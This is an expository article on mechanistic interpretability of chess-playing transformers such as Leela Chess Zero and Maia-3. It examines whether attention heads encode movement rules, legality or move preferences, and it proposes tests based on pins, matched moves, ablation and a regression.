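# Rule or preference: what attention heads encode in game-playing networks

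## What do "rule" and "preference" mean inside a game-playing network?

A chess-playing neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for every move. Several of the strongest recent ones are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one place to another. Researchers can draw what a head does on a chessboard, and many of these pictures look like the moves of chess pieces. For a given square, a picture might highlight the squares a knight's move away or those along a bishop's diagonals.

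Such a picture has at least two readings. The head may encode how knights move, which is the same in every game, or where the network is about to move this particular knight, which is a choice specific to one position. A network's chosen move is nearly always legal, so the two readings agree on many squares, and a few suggestive pictures won't show which is right.

Most of the evidence comes from two families of networks. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a network with a tree search, which tries out many continuations before choosing a move. Researchers usually study the network without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) does this with a version that has 15 layers of 24 heads each. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), plays without search and is designed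 to predict the move that a human of a given rating would make.

Leela's network and Maia-3 learn from different targets, so their preferences reflect different things. Leela's network learns to match the moves that an earlier network's search explored most, so its preferences approximate a strong engine's move choices. Maia-3 learns from human games on the website Lichess, so it favours moves that people at a given rating tend to play, good or bad. In both cases, "preference" is shorthand for a high output probability and doesn't imply that the network wants anything.

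### From 64 squares to a table of moves

Both networks treat each of the 64 board squares as one token, an element of the input sequence. In Maia-3, each square's token contains a list of twelve numbers that marks which kind of piece, if any, is on the square, another such list for each of the seven previous board positions, and two blocks of numbers for the players' ratings. The board flips so that the side to move is always at the same end.

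In the Leela version that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square token also carries a fixed list of 64 ones and zeros marking which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in a single move. The input therefore tells the network that d4 and e6 are connected, but the network has to learn that only a knight can make that move and detect whether a knight is there to make it.

Every square then has a running state, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which works on each square separately. After the last layer, an output stage called the policy head turns the 64 final states into the policy, the probability distribution over moves.

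### What one head reads and what it writes

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out the standard attention calculation for a chess transformer. Write x_i for the state of square i. For every pair of squares the head computes a score, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{64} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

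Here i is the query, the square that reads, and j is the key, the square it reads from. W^Q and W^K are matrices learned in training, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The term b_ij is an addition to the textbook formula. In Maia-3 and other Chessformers, it is the geometric attention bias (GAB), which carries most of the positional structure. A small sub-network generates it from a compressed summary of the whole board. The Leela network Jenner and colleagues studied has a similar add-on called smolgen.

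The 64 × 64 table of weights α is the attention pattern, which the pictures show. Each row sums to 1, so a head with no information would give every square a weight of 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Then comes a second step, with different matrices:

$$o_i = \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{64} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V \Big) W^O$$

The value matrix W^V determines what information the head extracts from each square it attends to, and the output matrix W^O determines how that information is added to the attending square's residual stream. The result, o_i, is the head's output.

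A head's attention pattern and what it writes are separate things, and a lot of confusion comes from treating the pattern as if it determined the output. If we flip the sign of W^V in a head and keep the input the same, the attention pattern stays identical but everything the head writes reverses, so a head that used to raise the score of knight moves might now lower it. A head can also have a sharp pattern and write almost nothing. And because the output is a weighted sum, a head that reads eight knight squares from d4 blends them into a single vector at d4. Whether that vector still distinguishes e6 from c6 depends on the values, which the attention pattern doesn't show.

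### The policy head

The final states have to become moves. Leela and Maia-3 both do this with a source-destination policy head, which has nearly the same form as the scoring step of attention. From each square's final state the network computes two vectors, s for the square as a starting point and t for the square as a destination. The raw score, or logit, of a move from i to j is their scaled product:

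$$\ell_{i \to j} = \frac{s_i \cdot t_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The result is another 64 × 64 table. Pawn promotions need extra entries, because a pawn that reaches the last rank can become any of four pieces. They add 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 entries to the table's 4,096, for a total of 4,352. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (David Litman, 2026) gives the same number of moves for Maia-3.

The logit of knight d4 to e6 therefore depends only on the final states of d4 and e6, so anything the network has computed about that move has to reach one of those two squares by the end. The policy is also a table of square-to-square scores, the same shape as an attention pattern, which makes the two easy to compare. A resemblance between them is weak evidence about whether a head encodes a rule or a preference when the only squares that score highly in both are legal knight moves.

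### Does training punish illegal moves?

Monroe and colleagues put the number of possible moves in standard engine notation at 1,968, so more than half of the table's 4,352 entries are not legal moves in any position. Monroe and Chalmers roughly estimate that about 20 moves are legal in a given position. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly across the entries would therefore put around 99.5% of it on illegal moves.

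What happens to that 99.5% depends on a detail of training. The usual loss compares the policy p with the target π:

$$L = -\sum_m \pi(m) \log p(m), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_m} = p(m) - \pi(m)$$

An illegal move has π(m) = 0. If the softmax runs over all entries, the gradient on its logit is p(m), so training pushes the logit down until the move's probability is negligible. This puts direct pressure on the network to represent legality. If the code instead masks illegal moves by setting their logits to minus infinity before the softmax, they drop out of the sum and their gradient is zero. The network then only has to rank the legal moves, because the chess program has already excluded the illegal ones.

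In *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, a bug report about an unmasked program, Timeroot (2018) explained that without a mask the output reflects how often a move is legal as much as whether it is good. Timeroot thought this was almost certainly hurting performance, but it might be useful to someone who wants to find legality inside a network.

Leela masks illegal moves. Monroe and Chalmers state that their policy head does this before the softmax to keep training stable, and Jenner and colleagues describe the same step in the older network they studied. *Move Prediction*, part of the documentation for lczerolens, a library for inspecting Leela networks, cautions users about simply taking the top entry in the raw policy output, since most networks have trained only on legal moves. Leela may not have used masking from the start. In *Learning to favor legal moves*, a 2018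 thread on the project's mailing list, early contributors were still debating whether to train illegal moves down to zero or ignore them.

Public sources don't establish whether Maia-3 was trained with illegal moves masked. Monroe and colleagues' account of the policy head includes no masking step. CSSLab describes its code repository, *Maia-3*, as inference code, and its model card, *Maia3-5M*, links to that repository for training and doesn't mention masks. The code for the predecessor, Maia-2, offers a hint. A GitHub user, mcognetta, pointed out that it was supposed to mask illegal moves when choosing a move but multiplied their logits by zero, which leaves them with some probability because exp(0) is 1. But that code applies to the finished network, which could have been trained with or without a mask. Claims about how much Maia-3 had to learn about legality should therefore stay provisional.

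A masked network still has reasons to represent the rules. To rate a knight move to e6, it has to take account of what the knight would attack from there and how the opponent could reply, and the mask covers neither. So a masked network probably represents how pieces move in some detail. It can more easily do without representing whether a particular move is legal in the current position. The mask also prevents us from testing whether Leela's network has learned legality by checking that illegal moves get zero probability, because the chess program sets those probabilities to zero whatever the network's raw logits are.

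### Rule-like and preference-like

We can now define "rule" and "preference" in a way that experiments can test. Both definitions apply to a measurement on a head for a given move, either the attention weight between the move's two squares or the effect of the head's output on the move's logit. The measurement is rule-like if it depends only on the position and the rules of the game, and stays the same however good the move is. It is preference-like if it varies with how much the network favours a move among moves with the same legal status.

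The last clause does the work. Comparing a favoured move with an illegal one tests nothing, because both readings predict a difference. The informative comparison is between two legal moves of the same knight, one with a probability of 70% and one with 2%. A rule-like measurement comes out the same for both, give or take noise. A preference-like one differs, and over many positions the difference goes with the policy. (One position is not enough. A head might favour central squares for reasons unrelated to either.)

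The definitions apply separately to a head's attention pattern and its output, so one can encode a rule while the other encodes a preference. Litman's *Fork around and find out part 3* describes a head in Maia-3 whose pattern is knight-shaped, and whose output supports strong knight moves and suppresses pointless ones.

"Rule" is also too coarse a word as it stands. Between pure geometry and liking for a move there are several grades:

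- movement on an empty board, meaning the squares a piece type reaches with nothing in the way;
- pseudo-legality, which also takes account of the occupied squares but allows a move that leaves the mover's own king in check;
- full legality, which excludes those moves too;
- tactical facts such as "an enemy pawn attacks this square", which follow from the position and the rules but bear on whether a move is wise;
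- liking for a move, which is the policy.

The first four are all rule-like under the definition. The fourth is easy to mistake for a preference, because a head that tracks a tactical fact will correlate with the policy even though it encodes no preference.

### A knight on d4

In an example position, White is to move and has a knight on d4. From there a knight can reach b3, b5, c2, c6, e2, e6, f3 and f5, but White's own pieces occupy c2 and f3, so six moves remain. Black pawns on a6 and g6 attack b5 and f5. The white king is on e1, a black rook is on d8, and the rest of the d-file is empty. The network's policy assigns a probability of 70% to moving the knight to e6.

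Moving the white king one square, to d1, makes the knight the only piece between the rook and the king. Every knight move leaves the file, so the knight has no legal move. This pin is a nearly ideal test because the knight and its eight squares are unchanged.

The table shows the attention pattern's row for the query square d4 under each grade. The values are idealised, with all of the head's weight on matching squares and spread evenly among those the grade does not distinguish.

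| What the head tracks | King on e1, knight free | King on d1, knight pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Movement on an empty board | all eight squares, 12.5% each | no change |
| Pseudo-legality | b3, b5, c6, e2, e6, f5, about 17% each | no change |
| Full legality | the same six, about 17% each | weight leaves all of them |
| Tactical fact (a pawn attacks the square) | b5 and f5, 50% each | no change |
| Liking for a move | e6, with 70% or more | weight leaves e6 |

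The two occupied squares, c2 and f3, distinguish bare movement from pseudo-legality, and the pin distinguishes pseudo-legality from full legality. The pin can't distinguish full legality from preference, because both predict that the weight moves away. Telling those two apart requires checking whether e6 stands out from the other five available squares when the knight is free.

Even this toy case has complications. Each row of the attention pattern must sum to 1, so a head that tracks full legality must still put its weight somewhere when the knight is pinned, perhaps on d4 itself or on some default square. A researcher who checks only whether attention to the knight squares disappears could mistake the default for a new signal. A pinned knight also still guards squares. Under the rules of chess, the black king may not step onto e6 while the knight stands on d4, even if the knight is pinned.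 So a head whose pattern survives the pin may be tracking what the knight controls, which is also a rule, and another part of the network may handle the pin.

Tactical facts can also be mistaken for preferences more easily than the table suggests. The knight would attack the rook on d8 from either e6, the network's favourite move, or c6, where the policy is much lower. A head that marks squares from which the knight attacks a rook will be active on e6, and anyone who checks only that square will conclude that the head encodes the network's choice. Checking c6 as well helps to show whether the head encodes the attack or the preference.

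In Leela, when the king steps to d1, the legal-move mask cuts the probability of knight to e6 from 70% to zero, whatever the network computes. The raw logit could stay as high as before without being penalized in training. If a Leela head ignores pins, one possible explanation is that training did little to discourage this.

### Four ways of testing beyond the picture

Looking at a pattern tests only α. Four other methods reach further into the network.

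Ablation means removing or replacing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Litman's *Fork around and find out part 2*, for example, deletes everything that one head writes to the residual stream and runs the network again. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a slightly altered position, such as the d4 board with the king a square to the left, to test whether that activation carries the difference between the two positions. A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact, such as "this knight is pinned", from the network's activations.

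The logit lens passes an intermediate layer's state through the output head to see which move the network would choose at that depth. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) extended it to Leela and found that play gets stronger from layer to layer, though the policy often changes unevenly. Litman acknowledges that the lens misses anything a layer represents in a form that the output head doesn't read.

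## What can be learned from the attention pattern alone?

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect about a head, because a single run of the network produces all of them. Jenner and colleagues inspected the patterns of Leela's 360 heads in random example positions and identified 22 "knight heads", 27 "bishop heads" and 29 "rook heads" by eye. These 78 piece movement heads make up a little over a fifth of all heads and are spread fairly evenly across the 15 layers. The researchers drew each head by fixing a random query square and colouring the board by how strongly that square attends to each of the others. Fixing the key and varying the query gives a similar picture.

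The pictures of knight heads use random query squares, and even at the start of a game only four of the 64 squares hold a knight. The query square in most of these pictures therefore probably didn't hold one, yet the knight shape still appears.

Monroe and Chalmers report this more directly for CF-240M, a later Leela-style transformer with 15 layers of 32 heads. They write that most of its heads each follow the movement of one type of piece (bishop, knight, rook or king). The patterns are fairly static across positions, and a head keeps its specialty even when that piece is no longer on the board. This majority is hard to compare with the fifth of heads in the older network because the networks differ, Jenner and colleagues give no count of king heads, and neither team states its criterion for a match.

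CF-240M also has heads with other recognisable patterns. One in layer 1 always attends to the opponent's queen, and one in layer 2 attends to squares of the same colour as the query. A head in layer 11 attends to the pieces that can move to the querying square. From e6, it would attend to a knight on d4 but not a bishop there, so its attention must depend on which piece stands where. Monroe and Chalmers found heads like this at every model size they studied, always in the second half of the layers, and suggest that they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers.

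Some attention patterns don't follow the moves of a piece. Head L12H12 in Leela often links the target square of the best move to the target square of the same player's next move. Jenner and colleagues found that the entry for this link was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of their puzzles. A fixed table of piece moves couldn't identify that entry, because it depends on the best line of play. But they kept only puzzles that Leela solves, where the best line and the network's preferred line always match, so the pattern could reflect either a tactical fact or a preference.

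### Where the shapes come from

The architecture explains a good part of why piece movement patterns are so stable. CF-240M has learned vectors a_ij for every pair of squares, which it adds to the query and the key before multiplying them. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d}\, e_{ij} = (x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^\top + (x_i W^Q)(a^K_{ij})^\top + a^Q_{ij}(x_j W^K)^\top + a^Q_{ij}(a^K_{ij})^\top$$

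The last term doesn't contain x, the state of the squares, so it has the same value in every game. A head can store a table of knight moves in that term, and the table remains even when no knights are left on the board.

GAB, the Chessformer counterpart, is more flexible. Its sub-network uses the compressed summary of the board to mix a stock of template maps, 128 of them in the largest Maia-3 model, which all layers share. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the resulting map and the dot-product scores (the part that comes from queries and keys), so the two parts multiply:

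$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp(\text{dot}_{ij}) \times \exp(\text{GAB}_{ij})$$

A square usually needs a decent score from both the dot product and GAB to receive much attention. Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a white rook on c1. The dot-product scores highlight important pieces, GAB highlights squares a rook's move away, and together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

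To check whether this division of labour is general, they ran Maia-3 on 30,000 random positions from Lichess blitz games and measured how similar the rows of each part are. The between-position figure is the correlation between a head's row for one query square, say d4, in one position and its row for the same square in another. The within-position figure is the correlation between a head's rows for two different query squares in the same position. Both are averaged over all heads.

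| Mean correlation | GAB | Dot-product |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different query squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

So the GAB row for d4 looks much the same from game to game and has almost nothing in common with the row for g1. The dot-product row changes with the position, but within a position it is nearly the same for every attending square, as we'd expect if it marks the pieces that matter at the moment.

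This fits the idea that GAB carries the geometry of piece movement, but it does not show that GAB encodes rules. Monroe and colleagues correlated each part only with itself, not with the legal moves or the policy. A fixed preference for central squares would also raise the between-position correlation, though no rule of chess favours the centre. Variation between positions does not imply preference either, because the attention of a head that tracked blocked lines perfectly would also vary.

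GAB can also change which piece's movement it matches. In head L14H11 of Leela-CF, the strongest Chessformer in the same paper, the bias covers a wide range of piece movement early in the game and shifts to king movement late in the game, when kings tend to leave shelter and become active. Someone who sampled only endgames would probably have labelled it a king head. The grades from empty-board movement to preference don't quite capture this shift. The rules determine which squares a king can reach, but attending to king moves at this stage reflects what is useful, without favouring any particular king move. Monroe and colleagues found that GAB adapts mainly to global features such as the stage of the game, and less to the locations of individual pieces. They call their interpretability results preliminary, and the evidence for the shift in L14H11 is two pictures.

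### Scoring a pattern

Scores make it possible to compare heads, and to notice when a resemblance is weaker than it looks. Let R(i) be the set of squares that a piece type reaches from square i on an empty board. The attention mass on that set, and the mass that a uniform head would put there, are:

$$M_i = \sum_{j \in R(i)} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad c_i = \frac{|R(i)|}{64}$$

For a knight on d4, R has eight squares, so chance is 8/64, or 12.5%. Chance differs a lot between pieces and between squares, as simple counting shows:

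| Piece | Squares reached on an empty board | Average over the board | Average chance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2 to 8 | 5.25 | 8.2% |
| King | 3 to 8 | 6.56 | 10.3% |
| Bishop | 7 to 13 | 8.75 | 13.7% |
| Rook | 14 | 14 | 21.9% |
| Queen | 21 to 27 | 22.75 | 35.5% |

A head with 25% of its attention on rook squares is barely above chance, while 25% on knight squares is three times chance. One way to put pieces on the same scale is to compute (M − c)/(1 − c), where M is the share of attention on the piece's squares and c is the share expected by chance. The result is 0 at chance and 1 when all the attention falls on those squares. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the knight squares around d4 scores (0.60 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 0.54.

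Comparing a head with a uniform baseline can still overstate how much geometry it encodes. A head that attends to the enemy queen from every square gets a high knight score whenever the queen is a knight's move from the query, even if the head contains no knight geometry. The dot-product correlation of 0.816 within positions suggests that this is a real risk in Maia-3. A fairer baseline is the average attention that the squares in R receive from all 64 queries in the same position. Only attention above that average can be attributed to the relation between the two squares.

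With a score in hand, a researcher can change the board and see what moves it:

- **Occupied squares.** In the example of the knight on d4, low weight on c2 and f3 points to pseudo-legality and not bare movement.
- **Blocked lines.** In the same example, the black rook on d8 can slide down to capture the knight on d4 but can't go past it. The squares to watch are d3, d2 and d1, which an evenly spread head would give 4.7% between them.
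- **Absent pieces.** Removing the knight from d4 shows whether the row depends on what stands on the query square. Removing every knight is a separate test, because GAB reads a summary of the whole board and could switch off a knight pattern that no knight can use.
- **Pinned pieces.** When the white king steps to d1 and the knight is pinned, the change in score has to be larger than the change from a king move that pins nothing, since any change to the board will disturb the pattern a little.

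A head that fails the test for blocked lines doesn't necessarily make the network play worse. A rook pattern that passes through pieces is useful for detecting the pin on the d-file, because some part of the network has to connect the rook on d8 with the king on d1, and the knight stands between them.

The published descriptions of piece movement heads in Leela and CF-240M are based on inspection by eye and include no scores for blocked lines or pins. They suggest that the heads encode the lowest grade, movement on an empty board. They are also evidence against one preference reading, since a head that shows a knight pattern around an empty square can't be encoding a preference for a knight move from that square when there is no knight there to move.

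The attention pattern could still contain a preference that the attention mass doesn't show, because the mass is a total and doesn't show how the head divides its weight within the set. A head with 7.5% on each of the eight knight squares has a mass of 60%, and so does one with 53% on e6 and 1% on each of the other seven. The even split fits a rule, but the uneven one looks much more like a preference.

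Any score of this kind also detects only the pattern its designer defined. Language model researchers have long looked for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) find them with an induction score, the average attention on the exact token pairs that literal copying would need. The score is useful as a first filter, but it misses heads that match more loosely. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, matches rhymes instead of identical words, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A chess head that attends to squares a knight could reach in two moves would get a low knight score for the same reason.

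### Does the output depend on the pattern?

A head with a perfect score may still write almost nothing, or something unrelated to the rule. Its output can also change while its pattern stays fixed, because the states of the squares it reads differ from game to game. For example, a head could use a fixed attention pattern that follows knight moves to collect information on whether each of those squares is safe, then raise or lower the logits of knight moves based on that information.

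Language researchers argued over a version of this problem in 2019. They had often explained why a model had, for example, rated a film review as positive by highlighting the words that received the most attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in two ways. They compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, including how much the output changes when the word is left out. They also changed the weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same prediction.

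Attention did badly on both tests. The weights didn't correlate strongly with the other measures, even though those measures agreed well with each other, and very different weights often produced nearly the same output. The argument is that if two contradictory heat maps lead to the same prediction, it is hard to call either of them the reason for it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later critique of explanation methods, cites these tests as a challenge to whether attention is dependable.

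Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead set the weights independently of those parameters, searching for new ones separately for each input. Their search therefore doesn't show that any single model would consistently produce the misleading weights.

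For chess heads, both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different claims. A knight pattern that recurs across thousands of positions comes from trained parameters, so it is good evidence that the network contains knight geometry. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection supports that inference. It gives much less support to the claim that the pattern caused the network to play a particular move, which Jain and Wallace doubted. Testing that claim requires an intervention, and Jenner and colleagues used ablation to see whether piece movement heads affect Leela's moves.

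More recent work also measures what heads write. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) study heads that fetch information from long texts. The usual detectors look for heads that attend to the same word the model then produces, so they miss heads that read a passage and express its meaning in other words. Gema, Alex and Minervini propose a score based on what a head writes. Litman's knight-patterned head in Maia-3 is a chess parallel. It suppresses what *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls "aimless" knight moves, which nobody could have inferred from its attention pattern.

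A finding about one network may also not hold in another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads with selective patterns in three language models of about a billion parameters and checked them by ablation. The procedure worked in all three models but identified different circuits. Leela and Maia-3 both have heads whose attention patterns resemble knight moves, but this is only weak evidence that those heads do the same job.

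### One head, several functions

An attention head can do more than one thing, so a label such as "knight head" may describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues give a clear example from Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps to track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, the same head also connects the two halves of long words that the model splits up ("interpret" and "ability"), and the two parts of a year ("1" and "776"). The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours differ inside the model as well as in how the examples look to a person.

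Browsing attention patterns can show that a behaviour exists without showing its limits. When the year in a fixed prompt was varied, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that hadn't appeared in any of the patterns browsed earlier. A chess head that seems to follow knights could have similar gaps, for instance when the knight is on the edge of the board, and a handful of random positions might not reveal them.

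Another of their heads shows a different way attention patterns can mislead. It attends between places, but in one text it attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the state of that "a". The later head was responding to this information, not to the word itself. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

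Something similar could easily happen on a chessboard. By the middle layers, the network's internal state for e6 contains whatever earlier heads have written there, perhaps that a fork is available from that square. Attention from d4 to e6 may depend on that fork, but the pattern alone can't distinguish this from attention based on how a knight moves.

Tools for opening up the score itself can help. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first use sparse autoencoders to break each token's state into features, directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. If the features v_f are active with strengths s_f at the query and t_g at the key, the score becomes a sum over pairs, apart from bias and error terms:

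$$e_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{f} \sum_{g} s_f\, t_g\, (v_f W^Q)(v_g W^K)^\top$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention. A second measure, the head loading, describes the head's output. It is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn a feature at the key into a feature at the query. Kamath and colleagues found several independent pairs contributing to the attention even in a single prompt. In a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model's attention to "Sue" came partly from a match on "Mary" and partly from a match on the names of aunts and uncles. They warn that their label for a head describes its role in the prompt they studied, which is probably not its only role.

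In Maia-3, this method would explain only part of an attention pattern. The sum covers the dot-product scores but not GAB, which comes from the whole board rather than the states of two squares and would need a separate explanation. The method also explains the score for only one pair of squares at a time, while each final weight depends on the scores for all 64 squares.

A function can also be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues modelled an attention layer with features that could draw on more than one head. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If chess networks are similar, Leela's 22 knight heads may share more or fewer than 22 functions. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where a head attends is linked to what information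 it moves, which gives some support to looking for clues about function in attention patterns. They describe all these results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace Leela's attention and feed-forward modules with sparse layers that approximate the same computation in smaller pieces, so the head is no longer the unit of analysis. In a case study, they trace tactical considerations through those pieces and check what they find by intervening on the network.

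Chess may also make attention heads seem easier to interpret than they are in other games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer for a strategy game in which players move armies over a grid and most of the map is hidden. Most of its 56 heads had no clean interpretation, and many seemed to change function when the game changed character, for example at first contact with an enemy unit. Part of the difference may come from the games themselves. Every army in Generals.io moves one cell at a time, so there is no equivalent of the knight's move for a head to specialise in, and the network's inputs don't provide ready-made geometry as Leela's do.

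One head was an exception, as its attention seemed to follow the likely location of the enemy general, the piece whose capture wins the game. Straka and colleagues checked this over 2,048 games by comparing the head's most attended patch of the map with the general's true location. After first contact, but before the general was visible, the most attended patch contained the general in 32% of turns, against 1.6% for a random guess among 64 patches. It was within one patch of the general in 79% of turns, against 12% for a random guess.

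The uniform baseline is too easy to beat here too, because the rules place the two generals at least 17 steps apart, so a head that always attended to the far side of the map would do better than a random guess. Before first contact, when little other information is available, the peak is within one patch in 23% of turns, about twice the chance figure. The rise to 79% is too large for a fixed bias toward the far side to explain, which suggests that the head uses what happens in the game. Straka and colleagues say that this supports reading the head as a map of plausible locations but doesn't establish that the policy uses the map.

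## Which positions tell a rule from a preference?

The moves a network favours are almost all legal, but they aren't a random sample of legal moves, because good moves are more often captures, checks and attacks on valuable pieces. A head that marks captures will therefore look like one that marks legal moves, since the captures it marks are legal, and also like one that marks the network's favourites, since many of those are captures. Analysing more games doesn't help distinguish these cases, because ordinary positions share the same correlations and a larger sample only measures them more precisely.

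Chess puzzles can make it harder to tell a rule from a preference. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network picks the winning move but the final output picks another. Of the winning moves, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, while 68.3% of the moves the network chooses instead are quiet. A head that marks checks, with no preference among moves, would therefore seem to track good moves and oppose the network's choice in these puzzles, but would seem to support that choice in puzzles Leela solves with checks.

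### Four contrasts that break the link

A better approach is to compare moves or positions that differ in one respect. Take again the knight on d4, which the network moves to e6 with a probability of 70%. Suppose the network gives only 5% to c6, even though the knight would attack the rook on d8 from either square.

| Contrast | Example | Rule-like head | Preference-like head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legal moves of one piece | Knight to e6 and knight to c6 | Same for both | Higher for e6 |
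| A pin makes the move illegal | White king steps to d1 | No change if it tracks movement, a drop on both squares if it tracks full legality | Large drop on e6, small drop on c6 |
| Another piece carries out the tactic | A pawn attacks king and queen at once, instead of a knight | Disappears if the rule concerns knights | Stays if the network likes the pawn move as much |
| The target moves away | Black rook stands on d7 instead of d8 | No change | Falls as far as the policy falls |

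Comparing two legal moves is the most direct test of preference, but how good the test is depends on how well the moves are matched. Knight to e6 and knight to c6 are both legal, neither puts the knight where a pawn can capture it, and both attack the rook. But e6 is nearer the centre, so a head with a fixed bias toward central squares would be mistaken for a preference head. Including positions in which the network prefers c6 fixes this.

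**The pin.** A drop on e6 alone can't separate full legality from preference, but adding c6 can. Write m for the attention weight and compare the two drops:

$$D = \big[m_{\text{free}}(e6) - m_{\text{pinned}}(e6)\big] - \big[m_{\text{free}}(c6) - m_{\text{pinned}}(c6)\big]$$

When the knight is free, an idealised legality head puts about 17% of its attention on each of the six available squares. When the knight is pinned, it puts none there, so attention to e6 and c6 drops by the same 17 points and D, the difference between the two drops, is zero. If a head's weights copy the policy instead, the pin reduces attention from 70% to zero on e6 and from 5% to zero on c6, so D is 65 points.

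A fork is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once, and pawns can fork as well as knights can. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman removed one knight-patterned head from the smallest Maia-3 model, and the scores of pawn forks barely changed. This shows that the head is specific to knights, but not that it encodes a rule, because a head that encodes a preference for good knight moves could also have no effect on pawn moves. The comparison with another piece therefore needs to be paired with a comparison between good and bad moves of the same piece.

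With the black rook on d7, it still attacks the knight down the open file and would still pin it against a king on d1. The knight can still legally move to e6 or c6, but neither move attacks the rook anymore, so both lose their point. A head that tracks the attack on the rook would also respond less here, so we still need to compare e6 with c6 to separate that tactical fact from a preference.

Edits of this kind don't always change the network's top move. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman deleted the enemy queen from 500 positions with a knight fork, so that the same knight move gave check but attacked no queen. It was still the network's top move in 172 of them, or 34%. In his running example, the knight move was checkmate with or without the queen. Researchers therefore have to measure the policy again after each edit to see whether the preference is gone.

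Litman also tried moving the enemy king, so that the knight attacks only the queen. This took more care because the position must stay legal, the king must not defend the square where the knight lands, and the knight's move must not uncover a check from another piece.

Jenner and colleagues automated the search for useful edits. They generated many random edits, each to a single square or piece, and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on the output of a weaker version. This favours edits whose importance a simple rule of thumb would miss. To separate rules from preferences with this procedure, a researcher would also have to sort the edits by whether the original move stays legal.

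Networks that see past positions pose a further problem. Maia-3 receives seven earlier boards along with the current one, so moving a rook from d8 to d7 on only the current board may look like a move that was just played. Monroe and colleagues repeat the earliest available board when the history is too short, so putting the edited board in all eight slots might solve this. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by finetuning Leela to work without past boards.

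### Putting everything into one regression

Matched examples take effort to build, and it is tempting to use every position and let statistics do the matching. The following regression is a constructed example of how this could work for a knight head. Let i be the square the knight stands on and j any other square:

$$\log \alpha_{ij} = c_i + \beta_G\, G_{ij} + \beta_L\, L_{ij} + \beta_P\, L_{ij}\,(\log \pi_{ij} - \bar{p}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

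G is 1 if the two squares are a knight's move apart and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the knight can legally move there. π is the probability that the network gives the move, and p̄ is the average of log π over legal moves. Multiplying the last term by L excludes illegal moves, since a masked network gives them a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The log of the attention weight equals the pre-softmax score e_ij minus a constant shared by the whole row. The intercept c_i, fitted separately for each knight in each position, absorbs that constant, so the regression is on the scores.

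A head that tracks only movement would have a large β_G, with β_L and β_P near zero. β_L would reflect sensitivity to occupied squares and pins, and β_P would reflect preference. If β_P were 0.5, a move ten times as probable as another would receive about 3.2 times the attention, other things equal.

The trouble is that other things are seldom equal. Every legal knight move is also a knight's move apart, so G and L nearly coincide. On the d4 board with the knight free, they differ on only two of the 64 squares, c2 and f3, and the whole estimate of β_L from that board rests on those two. Log policy has the same problem with captures and checks. If the other predictors explain a share R² of the variation in log policy, the uncertainty in β_P is:

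$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_P) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\log \pi)\,(1 - R^2)}$$

Here n is the number of legal moves, and σ² is the variance of the errors. With an R² of 0.75, the standard error doubles.

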